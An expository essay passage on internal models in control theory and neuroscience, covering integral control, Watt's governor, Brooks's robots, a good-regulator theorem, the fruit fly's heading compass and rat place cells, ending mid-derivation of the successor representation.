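A simple controller sets the heating *u* in proportion to the error *e*, so *u* = *k* · *e*. The temperature stops changing when the heating equals the heat loss *d*, which happens at an error of *d*/*k*. With a loss of 2 degrees an hour and *k* = 0.5, the room stays 4 degrees too cold. This controller can never remove the error, because without an error it produces no heat. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, notes that a stronger response makes the error smaller but requires high gain, so the controller amplifies whatever it receives. With *k* =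 5, the error would be only 0.4 degrees, but the heating would react ten times as strongly to every fault in the thermometer.

Now give the controller a stored value, *z*, which rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm:

*u* = *k* · *e* + *z*

rate of change of *z* = *c* · *e*

The room and the controller can both settle only if *e* = 0, which requires *z* to equal *d*. With *c* = 1/16, a room that starts 4 degrees too cold, with *z* at zero, is still about 0.8 degrees too cold after 12 hours. After 24 hours the error is below 0.1 degrees and *z* is almost 2, although no one gave the controller a figure for the room's heat loss. If someone opens a window and the loss rises to 3, the error returns for a while and drives *z* up to 3.

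Engineers call this integral control, because *z* adds up past errors. It amounts to a very small internal model, because when the error is zero, *z* follows the same rule as a constant loss, "stay the same". The model contains nothing about the walls, the window or the weather.

A disturbance with a more complicated rule requires a larger model. Suppose the loss swings between 1 and 3 degrees an hour over each day. The same controller lets the room's temperature swing about 2 degrees above and below the target every day. To remove the swing, the controller needs stored values that go through a 24-hour cycle by themselves, while the error adjusts the cycle's size and timing. Such a controller resembles one of the tide predictor's rotating shafts, except that people had to measure the tide's size and timing in advance.

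The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the general result for linear systems in 1976. If a controller removes the error completely, and still does so when the system's properties change slightly, it must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The requirement about slight changes matters because a controller with *u* = *k* · *e* + 2 and no adjustable *z* would work perfectly at a loss of exactly 2, but at 2.5 the room would be 1 degree too cold.

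Sontag, in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, describes the internal model principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical conditions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind a general version that Wonham developed with the control theorist John Hepburn:

1. The environment generates the disturbances by a rule of its own, which neither the controller nor the thing under control affects.
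2. From any starting state, the whole system eventually reaches its target and stays there.
3. While the system is on target, the controller runs by itself, without depending on its input.
4. Once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of everything else.

Once the heated room has settled, each heat loss *d* corresponds to one stored value *z*, and *z* follows its own rule as long as the error is zero. This correspondence meets the homomorphism condition from the clock example, with the controller as the simplified system, so the controller is a model.

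Baltieri and colleagues criticise two of the assumptions. A controller cannot run by itself while on target if there is noise and the target is a range rather than an exact value. For example, a thermostat that has to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees while people come and go must respond to the temperature before it leaves that range. They also find it hard to justify the one-to-one pairing of environment states with states of everything else. Without that pairing, they can prove only that the controller models the entire settled system, including the room and the controller itself, rather than the environment alone.

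Conant and Ashby had called feedback from errors a primitive method, because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. They preferred regulators that respond to the causes of errors, and gave the example of a cow. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin respond first, and its brain temperature rises without falling beforehand. Integral control shows that feedback from errors can work better than they suggested if the disturbance follows a rule, since the stored value prevents an error from returning once the controller has corrected it. Their criticism holds if the disturbance is completely irregular, because past errors then don't help to predict it.

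### Watt's governor

The engineer James Watt fitted steam engines with a governor in the 1780s to keep their speed steady when the load or the steam pressure changed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

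In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to question whether intelligent behaviour requires internal representations. He contrasted the governor with an imaginary computer that does the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, measuring the steam pressure, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. The computer would need symbols for speed and pressure and would work in separate steps, whereas Watt's governor does the job very well with neither.

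Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the speed of the engine. In his view, an equation for the movement of the arms explains everything the governor does, and calling the angle a representation adds nothing. The angle is correlated with the speed, but he held that correlation is not enough for representation, and the simple correlation holds only while the engine runs steadily, because the arms take time to move. Finally, the angle affects the speed at the same time as the speed affects the angle. He thought representation was too simple a notion for this continuous two-way influence, which he called coupling.

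When the engine runs steadily, the angle θ between an arm and the vertical satisfies

cos θ = *g* / (*l* · Ω²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the arm and Ω the speed of the spindle in radians per second. Arms half a metre long stand at about 44 degrees when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, and at 60 degrees when it makes 60. Below about 42 turns a minute they hang straight down. The angle therefore preserves the order of the higher speeds and merges all the lower ones.

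The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does stand for the speed, because the valve has to respond to the engine's speed and can do so only through the arms, whose angle varies with that speed. This explains why Watt put the arms there, which the equation of motion alone doesn't.

Bechtel's account of what the arms are for is more convincing. The time lag is also a weak objection, since a mercury thermometer lags behind the temperature too, and its reading still represents the temperature. But van Gelder was right that the governor controls the engine without anything like a model of the engine or its load. If a factory owner connects more looms, the engine needs more steam, so the arms have to settle at a lower angle, which they can do only if the engine runs more slowly. If the new load requires the valve opening that goes with an arm angle of 55 degrees, the spindle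 turns about 56 times a minute instead of 60. The governor has the same fault as the heater with *u* = *k* · *e*. Nothing in it adds up past errors and comes to match the load, so the error remains, as we would expect from the internal model principle.

### Robots that look instead of remembering

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar case with machines he had built. Many earlier robots used their sensors to build a detailed map, planned a route on it and only then moved. This was slow, and it went wrong if something in the room moved before the robot did. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Brooks argued that it was better to use the world "as its own model".

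Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors directly to movement. In one early robot, the lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force that pushed the robot away from an obstacle. A second layer sent it in a new random direction from time to time, and a third made it head for distant places. No part of the robot combined the readings into a map. Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans. Its arm started to reach out when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal that Herbert had lined itself up with a can, and its hand closed when something interrupted a beam of light between the fingers.

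Brooks's approach has the advantage that the world is never out of date, but it works only if the robot's sensors can pick up the facts it needs when it needs them. A gunner can't see where an aircraft will be in ten seconds, which is why the anti-aircraft predictors needed an internal model. Internal states in Brooks's robots can still stand for something. By Bechtel's standard, Herbert's stationary wheels stood for the presence of a can, because indicating a can was what made them useful to the arm.

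### A theorem for every good regulator

Virgo and colleagues start from cases like these, in which artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a theorem that covers these creatures, thermostats and animals, using a different notion of a model. In their sense, an agent has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment.

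Time passes in steps. The agent is in an internal state *x* and the environment is in a state *y*, and each step goes as follows:

1. The agent's state *x* determines its action.
2. The action and the environment's state *y* determine the environment's next state, *y*′, and a sensor reading.
3. The reading and *x* determine the agent's next state, *x*′.

An observer chooses a good set G of pairs (*x*, *y*) that count as success. For a thermostat, G could contain every pair with an acceptable room temperature, and for an animal, every pair with an acceptable body temperature, whatever is happening outside. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R, called a regulating set, such that a step from any pair in R leads to a pair in R. If the agent and its environment start in R, they never leave G.

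Take a thermostat with two states, "on" and "off". The room gets one degree warmer in each step when the heater is on, and one degree colder when it is off. At the end of each step, the sensor reads "low" at 19 degrees or below, "middle" at 20, and "high" at 21 or above. A low reading switches the thermostat on, a high reading switches it off, and a middle reading leaves it as it was. The observer wants the room to stay between 19 and 21 degrees.

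There are six pairs in the good set, since each of the three temperatures can occur with the thermostat on or off. But if it is on at 21 degrees, the room reaches 22 in the next step, and if it is off at 19, the room falls to 18. The other four pairs form a cycle:

(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19)

These four pairs are the regulating set, so the thermostat is a good regulator.

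Virgo and colleagues turn a regulating set into a belief map. For each internal state *x*, let

B(*x*) = all *y* such that (*x*, *y*) is in R.

If the thermostat is on, the observer interprets it as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. If it is off, the belief is that the room is at 20 or 21. Each belief is a set of possible temperatures, with no probabilities assigned to them.

The beliefs have to change as a sensible person's would. The person starts with the temperatures that seem possible, works out where each would lead, and crosses out those that don't fit the new reading. The temperatures left over must all be in the belief that goes with the agent's next state:

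| Thermostat | Possible now | Possible after the step | Reading | Left over | Next state | Its belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19, 20 | 20, 21 | middle | 20 | on | 19, 20 |
| On | 19, 20 | 20, 21 | high | 21 | off | 20, 21 |
| Off | 20, 21 | 19, 20 | middle | 20 | off | 20, 21 |
| Off | 20, 21 | 19, 20 | low | 19 | on | 19, 20 |

In each row, the belief contains the temperature left over, so the belief map is consistent. Each belief also contains a temperature that the person could have ruled out. Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget in this way, and a thermostat with only two states cannot avoid it.

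The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator, with a given G and R, exactly when the observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about that environment and as believing at every step that its goal is met. The proof has three parts:

- A step from any pair in R stays in R exactly when the belief map is consistent. To say that (*x*, *y*) is in R is to say that *y* is in B(*x*). So "if (*x*, *y*) is in R, then (*x*′, *y*′) is in R" means the same as "if *y* is in B(*x*), then *y*′ is in B(*x*′)", and this is the condition that the table checks.
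- R lies inside G exactly when every environment state in B(*x*) is acceptable for that *x*. For the thermostat, both beliefs contain only temperatures between 19 and 21.
- R is non-empty exactly when at least one internal state has a belief that allows something.

The proof needs none of the special assumptions of the internal model principle. It is short because B and R contain the same information in two forms, which also limits what the theorem can show about the inside of an agent. The table uses the rule that the room warms by one degree when the heater is on, but that rule is part of the observer's description, while the thermostat contains one switch with two positions.

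### What the observer chooses

Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the agent. The observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what counts as success, and which regulating set to use if there are several. Suppose another observer accepts any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees. The same four pairs are still a regulating set, but the largest such set now has eight pairs. If this observer uses the largest set, "on" stands for 18 to 21 degrees and "off" for 19 to 22, so the beliefs are vaguer even though the thermostat is the same.

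But an observer can't choose just any interpretation. Interpreting "on" as the belief that the room is at 21 degrees and "off" as the belief that it is at 19 would be inconsistent, because a room at 21 degrees with the heater on would reach 22, which neither belief allows. Here Virgo and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and that the patterns that make this possible are real.

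The observer's model can also differ from the real environment. Suppose the heater breaks while the thermostat is on at 20 degrees. The room cools to 19 and the sensor gives a low reading, which is impossible under the model. The person in the example would have crossed out every temperature, so the consistency condition would allow any belief to come next. The thermostat stays on as the room keeps cooling, and the observer still interprets this as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. The theorem guarantees correct beliefs only in an environment where regulation succeeds.

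### The doorstop

A doorstop that holds a door open is also a good regulator by this definition, so it must have a model. It has only one internal state, so its belief map has a single entry, which is the entire regulating set. This set could be, for example, every situation in which the door is open and the wind is too weak to move the doorstop. The belief never changes, however complicated the environment is. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and don't think the observer has to take it seriously. The regulator of the greenhouse in the cave is trivial in the same way.

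Baltieri and colleagues define a related kind of trivial model for the internal model principle. Suppose a system has two parts, such as a clock and the weather, that each follow their own rule and don't affect each other. The clock satisfies their definition of a model of the whole system because its readings follow one another correctly, but those readings don't help predict the weather.

At the other end of the scale, Virgo and colleagues give the example of a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's internal state changes with almost everything that happens in the case, and so do the beliefs the observer attributes to the detective. They suggest a model becomes less trivial as the agent becomes more "intertwined" with its environment, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

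The two-state thermostat is closer to the doorstop than to the detective, though its beliefs do change. Watt's governor would come somewhere between them if we divided its motion into steps and counted the movement of the arms, as well as their angle, as part of its internal state. Each state would then correspond to a range of engine speeds, which would shift as the arms rose and fell. Virgo and colleagues suggest that models and coupling are two aspects of the same thing. If so, van Gelder and Bechtel were describing the same fact about the governor in different ways.

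But changing beliefs are not enough to distinguish the governor from things that nobody would credit with a model. If someone gently rocks a bowl with a marble in it, the marble stays in the bowl, and its position and speed at any moment correspond to a certain range of tilts. An observer could therefore interpret the marble as having beliefs about the tilt, which change from moment to moment. The marble has nothing like the governor's linkage to the valve, though, which Watt put there so that the engine would respond to its own speed.

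## The fruit fly's compass

About fifty nerve cells near the centre of a fruit fly's brain keep track of which way the fly is facing. These cells are called EPG neurons, or compass neurons. Their input branches form a ring, with each cell covering one wedge. Researchers can film the activity in this ring while a fly walks, and can also move it to another part of the ring to see whether the fly steers differently.

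In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) used flies whose compass neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active. They fixed the fly's head under a laser microscope and let it walk on a 6-millimetre foam ball floating on air. When the fly turned the ball, a bright stripe moved round a curved screen, as a distant landmark would appear to if the fly had really turned.

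The researchers divided the ring into 16 wedges of 22.5 degrees each. In all 15 flies, a single patch of activity, about 82 degrees wide on average, moved round the ring as the fly turned. To test whether the patch was a picture of the stripe, they showed nine flies a scene with several stripes. A picture of this scene would have been wider and more complicated, but there was still one patch, about 85 degrees wide. When they made a single stripe jump by 60 or 120 degrees while the fly was walking, the patch usually moved to match.

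In complete darkness the patch still followed the turns of 11 flies, so the ring must also receive signals about the fly's own movement. But errors built up, and the patch often missed slow turns. In another test in darkness, the patch moved on average only about half as far as the fly had turned the ball. At that rate, after one full turn the fly would face its original direction, but the patch would be on the opposite side of the ring. Some of this error may come from the apparatus, because a fly with a fixed head may misjudge its own turns. Kim, Rouault and colleagues found in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017) that when tethered flies flew in darkness, the patch seldom followed their turns at all. They suggest that the flies lacked the usual signals from the halteres, small organs behind the wings that sense rotation.

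When a fly stopped walking in the dark, the patch usually stayed where it was, sometimes for more than 30 seconds. Seelig and Jayaraman compared its position before and after 499 pauses, which lasted 6.7 seconds on average. The average change was close to zero, but the standard deviation was about 44 degrees, so the remembered heading could be wrong by tens of degrees after a single pause.

### How a ring attractor works

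A ring attractor is a network in which activity settles into one patch that can rest anywhere on a ring. Theorists proposed such networks decades ago to explain how mammals keep track of their heading. They work as follows:

1. Neighbouring cells excite one another, so a patch can keep itself going after the input that started it has stopped.
2. Active cells also inhibit cells all round the ring, which stops the patch from spreading and prevents a second patch from surviving. *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) calls these first two sets of connections the "stabilization circuit".
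3. When the animal turns, other cells excite the neurons on one side of the patch, and the patch moves that way.

*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017) describes the cells that do the third job in the fly, called P-EN neurons. They come in two sets, one for each direction of turn. Both sets receive a copy of the patch and send it back to the ring slightly displaced, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. During a turn, the set for that direction is more active, so it pushes the patch round the ring.

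Kim and colleagues tested whether the compass neurons behave like this. They gave the cells a second protein that made them active when lit, and shone a laser on one part of the ring for about a second in 13 flies. A new patch formed there and the old one faded. After the laser went off, the new patch stayed in place or slid gradually round the ring. If the cells had only competed with one another, without exciting their neighbours, the patch should sometimes have jumped to a distant wedge. The experiment also shows that the compass neurons help to produce the patch and don't just display the result of a calculation made elsewhere.

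### Holding any angle with a few cells

The fly's ring has far fewer cells than theorists thought a ring attractor needed. They expected the patch in a ring with so few cells to drift to the nearest of a few resting places, as a marble rolls into the nearest dip on a bumpy track. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (2020) simulated the fly's circuit and found this kind of drift within three seconds of removing the input. But *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) found no sign of such resting places in real flies walking in darkness.

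They then proved that a ring of only four cells can hold any angle. Call the cells north, east, south and west, and suppose the patch lies between north and east, with activity *a* in the north cell, *b* in the east cell and none in the others. In their model, each cell's activity fades on its own but also renews itself through local excitation of strength *J*. Both cells receive the same inhibition, which cancels out when we take the difference between them:

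rate of change of (*a* − *b*) = (*J*/4 − 1) · (*a* − *b*).

If *J* is exactly 4, the right-hand side is zero and the difference never changes. Equal activity in the two cells represents north-east. If the north cell is three times as active as the east cell, the patch points about 18 degrees east of north and stays there. Every other split is just as stable, so two cells can cover a quarter of the circle, and the four pairs of neighbouring cells cover all of it.

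The drawback is that *J* has to be almost exactly right. If it is 3.6, the difference shrinks by about a tenth in each unit of time and the patch drifts to north-east. If it is 4.4, the difference grows until the patch points north or east. Random noise also moves the patch, more in a small ring than in a large one. Noorman and colleagues don't know whether the fly's brain is tuned this finely. They suggest that cell properties that their model leaves out may keep the patch steady instead.

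### An arbitrary offset

No wedge of the ring stands for north, or for any other fixed direction. When the stripe is straight ahead, the patch may be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another. It can also change between trials with the same fly. If we call this difference the offset, then

position of the patch = heading + offset,

where both angles start again from zero after 360 degrees. If the fly turns right by 90 degrees, the heading and the position of the patch both change by 90 degrees, whatever the offset is. The ring therefore meets the homomorphism condition from the clock example as long as the patch keeps up with the fly. It preserves which headings are next to each other, how far apart they are, and the fact that a full turn leads back to the start. The hours on the clock could likewise be matched with the ring of lamps starting from any lamp.

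The patch can even move through a different angle from the stripe. Seelig and Jayaraman's screen covered only 270 degrees, and the stripe skipped the gap behind the fly, but the patch still made one full circuit of the ring each time the stripe crossed the screen.

An offset does no harm if it stays the same while the fly relies on it. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026) allows for this in its definition of an insect's "compass", which requires each neuron to match the same outside direction over the times and distances that matter for the behaviour, but allows the match to be different on the next occasion.

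### How landmarks become tied to the ring

The offset is arbitrary because the fly has to learn how each new scene relates to its ring. Some visual neurons inhibit the compass neurons when a bright feature appears at a particular position in the fly's view. When one of these visual neurons is active together with the compass neurons in a wedge, its inhibition of that wedge weakens. Abbott (2021) describes the result as a place of reduced inhibition on the ring for each heading. The next time the fly has the same view, that wedge is the least inhibited, so the patch tends to move there. The offset therefore depends on where the patch happened to be when the fly first looked around.

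This resembles Hayek's idea of a linkage because it records which events occurred together, although here learning weakens an inhibitory connection.

A symmetrical scene causes trouble for this kind of learning. If the scene has two identical stripes on opposite sides of the fly, the view is the same after half a turn, so each view occurs with the patch in two opposite wedges and should become tied to both. Seelig and Jayaraman showed such a scene to seven flies. There was still only one patch, and it usually stayed tied to one of the stripes even when the other was in front of the fly. The fly could not have told the two headings apart by sight, so the ring must have kept them apart by keeping the patch's earlier position and updating it as the fly turned. In a few cases the patch switched from one stripe to the other. Such a switch shifts every heading half a circle around the ring but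 keeps the relations among the headings.

### From the compass to a turn

So far the evidence shows that the patch follows the fly's heading, but the fly might not use it. Kim and colleagues found a first sign that it does. In 47 trials with ten flying flies, moving the patch with a laser made the flies turn more than they did in 98 control trials. The turns varied more after larger shifts of the patch.

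Green, Vijayan and colleagues (2019), in *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal*, studied flies trying to keep to one direction. A walking fly often keeps the stripe at the same angle, such as 45 degrees to its right, for tens of minutes, and turns back to that angle if the stripe jumps. According to Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals*, when the researchers rotated the patch by stimulating compass neurons, the flies slowed down and turned by a matching amount, as if they had strayed from their course. Green and colleagues concluded that the fly compares the patch with a goal direction stored elsewhere.

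In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (2024), Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues found a second patch that represents this goal, in cells called FC2 neurons. They made the stripe jump by 90 degrees and selected trials in which the fly later returned to its old course. In five flies the compass patch moved by about 90 degrees, as the heading had, while in seven others the FC2 patch on average stayed where it was.

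They then used a laser to place the FC2 patch at one of two positions, about half the structure's width apart. The 16 flies in this experiment turned to a different direction for each position. The two directions were 166 degrees apart on average, close to the 173 degrees the researchers expected from the laser's positions. In ten control flies without the light-sensitive protein, the laser had no such effect.

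Lighting up the same position sent different flies in different directions relative to the stripe. This makes sense if each fly stores its goal with the same arbitrary offset as its heading. The offset then cancels:

(goal + offset) − (heading + offset) = goal − heading.

The fly can therefore work out how far to turn without anything in its brain that stands for a fixed compass direction.

The comparison takes place in 24 cells called PFL3 neurons, which receive both signals. Some promote right turns and the others left turns. Let *x* be the number of degrees by which the goal lies to the right of the fly's heading. In a simplified version of the model that Mussells Pires and colleagues propose, the total activity of each group varies as

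right = cos(*x* − 70°)

left = cos(*x* + 70°)

and the fly turns according to the difference, which works out at about 1.9 · sin *x*. If the goal is 30 degrees to the right, the right group is at 0.77 and the left at −0.17 (that is, below its average level), so the fly turns right. When the fly faces its goal, the two groups are equal and it walks straight on. The 70 degrees comes from recordings, in which each group was most active when the fly's heading was about that far from its goal.

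The difference is also zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal. In this case, a related group, the PFL2 neurons, makes the fly walk more slowly and turn faster. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the three groups receive copies of the heading signal shifted by about 120 degrees from one another.

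Stimulating the PFL3 outputs on one side of the brain made flies turn to that side in 92% of trials. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) traces the pathway further, to DNa02, a cell that carries signals out of the brain and whose activity predicts the fly's larger turns.

### What the compass can guide

Mussells Pires and colleagues also tested flies without a working compass. They blew air at a fly from a fixed direction for 30 seconds, and the fly turned to face the wind. After the wind stopped, normal flies used the stripe to keep walking in that direction. Flies with disabled compass neurons still faced the wind while it blew, because a fly that feels wind on its left only has to turn left, but they lost the direction once the wind stopped. Disabling about 10 of the 24 PFL3 neurons had a smaller effect. Those flies could hold between 0.55 and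 1.33 fewer of the six directions tested, about the reduction the model predicted.

A fly can remember a goal for much longer than this experiment lasted. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (Weisman, Mohren and colleagues, 2025) describes an apparatus in which a fly can live on its ball for at least two weeks, fed on drops of sugar. Flies in it kept to a consistent direction for days or weeks. Either the offset stays the same for that long, or the fly corrects its stored goal when the offset changes. The FC2 patch is probably not the long-term store, since Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw it drift while the fly's goal seemed unchanged.

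With a goal direction, the compass can keep a fly on a straight course, but it doesn't track where the fly is or how far it has walked. If a gust carried a fly a metre sideways without turning it, the patch would stay in the same place. The fly would walk on parallel to its old path and could miss the food it was heading for. To correct its course, it would need a new goal direction from another part of the brain that kept track of its position. Mussells Pires and colleagues think the same steering cells could then guide it to the food.

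## The rat's map of places and routes

The fly's compass tracks only which way the fly is facing. To find its way back to food, a rat also needs to know where it is. In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), Edward Tolman argued that rats learn a map of their surroundings. His opponents thought that rats learn a chain of responses, in which the first corner of a maze triggers a left turn, the next corner a right turn, and the food at the end strengthens every link. Tolman compared the brain in their theory to a telephone exchange, and in his own to a map room.

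Some of Tolman's evidence came from rats that had wandered through a maze for days without finding any food. When the experimenters put food at the end, these rats soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. Food could not have strengthened their earlier turns, so they must have learned something about the maze.

His most famous experiment tested whether rats could take a shortcut. They learned to cross a platform and follow a path with several right-angled turns to some food, with a lamp behind it. After each rat had made five full runs, the experimenters blocked the path and added 18 new ones, spread out from the platform like the sun's rays. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been. The experimenters left six short paths out of the count, so only four or five rats would have taken that path by chance.

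Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat this result. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments with this kind of maze and found that animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32% they preferred the paths next to the old one, which could mean they were trying to repeat a learned response. Some of the successes are also doubtful. One involved only four blind rats, and in others the subjects were people who were heading for a visible cue. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that later psychologists have misread Tolman by treating the 1948 article as his break with behaviourism.

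### Place cells and grid cells

Recordings from the brain provide better evidence for a map. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus, now called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is in one area, known as the cell's place field. Grid cells, which another group described in 2005, are in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) also mentions boundary cells, which respond to nearby walls. Place cells that lie side by side in the hippocampus often have place fields far apart, so the map isn't laid out in the tissue as the fly's ring is. But as the rat runs, cells with overlapping place fields fire at nearly the same time, so their firing preserves which places are next to each other.

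### Sequences that run ahead of the rat

Once researchers know the place fields of a hundred or so cells, they can estimate the rat's position from the cells' firing alone. They work out how likely that firing would be at each position and pick the position where it would be most likely. When the rat is standing still, the estimate is sometimes a place on the other side of the room, and a rapid series of these estimates traces a path.

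Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded these paths in four rats. The arena was two metres square and had 36 small wells, only one of which held liquid chocolate at a time. On each trial, a rat first had to find the chocolate in an unpredictable well. It could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed the same all day but changed the next day. For the first 19 trials of each day, every trip home started from a different well, so the rat could not repeat a route.

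They found 2,028 sequences, each lasting about a tenth of a second and tracing a path 40 centimetres to 2 metres long. Sequences that began while the rat was away from home ended at the home much more often than anywhere else. These sequences also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This was true in the first 19 trials and when the rat went somewhere other than home.

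These sequences look like Hayek's idea of trying out actions on a model, but the arena was open, so the rats never had to plan a way round an obstacle. Pfeiffer and Foster did not settle whether the sequences could find such a route. The review *The hippocampus as a generative model* also describes an experiment in which the sequences did not match the animal's next choice. The sequences led to places where the animal had found rewards before, or that it had not visited recently. The review suggests that such sequences may improve the model for later use, rather than determine the next move.

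Another kind of sequence occurs while a rat is moving. Between 6 and 12 times a second, activity sweeps from cells with place fields at or behind the rat to cells with place fields ahead of it. On a narrow track, "ahead" and "towards the goal" are usually the same direction. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) separated the two directions with a maze of small platforms that rise and fall. A rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring ones rise, then chooses between them, so it often has to move sideways or even away from its goal.

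Across 137,651 sweeps in five rats, the sweeps pointed towards the remembered goal more consistently than in the direction the rat was moving or facing. When four of the rats had to find a new goal, the sweeps pointed more towards it than towards the old one. The sweeps were also more closely aligned with the goal before correct choices than before mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for the rat's distance from the goal. The evidence for this last difference is modest because the study had only five rats.

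The direction of a sweep did not predict the rat's next movement, so the sweeps may supply the direction of the goal while some other process chooses the platform. Goal-directed sweeps do not appear in every task, though. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) found that when rats looked for food in wells, the brief bursts of activity typical of rest represented the goal, but there were no goal-directed sweeps.

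### Changing behaviour through place cells

A sequence could match the rat's future path without affecting it. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) switched on chosen place cells to test whether they affect behaviour. Their mice ran along a two-metre virtual track with their heads fixed under a microscope. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to stop in an unmarked reward zone, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times elsewhere, it failed the trial.

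The researchers found cells with place fields in the reward zone and used a laser to activate them when the mouse was still near the middle of the track. On average, about 14 of the targeted cells responded. In 12 sessions with eight mice, the mice licked more at that point, as they normally would in the reward zone. Activating a larger number of cells without place fields did not have this effect. In another nine sessions, the researchers activated cells with place fields near the start of the track. The mice then ran past the reward zone more often than in the sessions that targeted reward-zone cells, as we would expect if they thought they were further back than they really were.

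This shows that place cells help to guide behaviour, but it concerns where the animal seems to be now, not the route it is planning. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (2026) comes closer to planning. Its rats had to remember which of several sand-filled wells contained food. While they were still in the start box, some of their hippocampal cells already represented possible destinations, the correct one most strongly. Inhibiting the hippocampus at this stage caused errors in rats trained to remember places relative to the room, but not in rats trained to remember them relative to their own bodies. The inhibition affected far more than the sequences, so this still doesn't show that the sequences themselves determine the route.

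A rat can sometimes find its way without this map. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals could take new routes to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus. The hippocampus may matter most when the goal changes location, as it did every day in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena.

### Distorted grids and impossible spaces

The shape of an enclosure can distort the regular pattern in which grid cells fire. When researchers discovered this pattern, some of them thought it might work like graph paper, giving the brain a fixed scale for measuring distances. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) discusses a 2015 experiment by Julija Krupic and colleagues, who compared grid cells in square and trapezoidal enclosures. The pattern was similar in the two halves of the square but differed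 between the halves of the trapezoid, and stretching the square's pattern to fit the trapezoid could not explain the difference. A rat that measured distance by counting the places where a grid cell fired could therefore get different answers for two equal distances.

Inner walls also affect the grid. In a maze of parallel corridors joined by hairpin bends, the pattern broke into pieces that often repeated in every other corridor. In two connected rooms, grid cells at first had the same pattern in each room. Over several days of exploration, this changed into a single pattern that extended across both. The early pattern preserved how places were arranged within each room but did not distinguish matching places in the two rooms, which the rat would need to tell apart if only one room had food.

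Stachenfeld and colleagues describe an experiment in which people explored a virtual city where they could teleport between some places but had to take long, winding paths between others. Hippocampal activity became more similar for places that were close together in either distance or travel time, and each had an effect even after the researchers controlled for the other. A flat map generally cannot show both to scale. If teleporters put four places one minute from each other, a map of the travel times would need four points all the same distance apart, but only three points can be arranged that way on a flat surface.

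William Warren and colleagues (2017) had people walk through a virtual hedge maze with two hidden "wormholes", which moved them to another part of the maze and rotated them. They learned to use the wormholes as shortcuts but did not report noticing them. When they later tried to walk straight to an object, the wormholes strongly biased the direction they chose. Warren and colleagues concluded that people learn a network of places whose links have rough distances and angles, which need not be consistent with one another. Such a network is more like Hayek's railway map than a map drawn to scale, although Hayek's map had no distances.

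### A map of expected visits

Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that place cells represent where the rat is likely to go next, as well as where it is now. Their theory uses the successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For each place, this representation stores how many times the animal can expect to visit every other place from there, with later visits given less weight.

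Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the rat's policy chooses action *a* in place *s*. Combining this with the transition function gives the probability of going from *s* to *s*′ in one step:

T(*s*, *s*′) = the sum of π(*a* | *s*) · P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) over all actions *a*.

These probabilities form a table, or matrix, T. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on. If a visit one step away counts for γ, a visit two steps away for γ², and so on, with γ less than 1, the table of expected visits is

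M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹.

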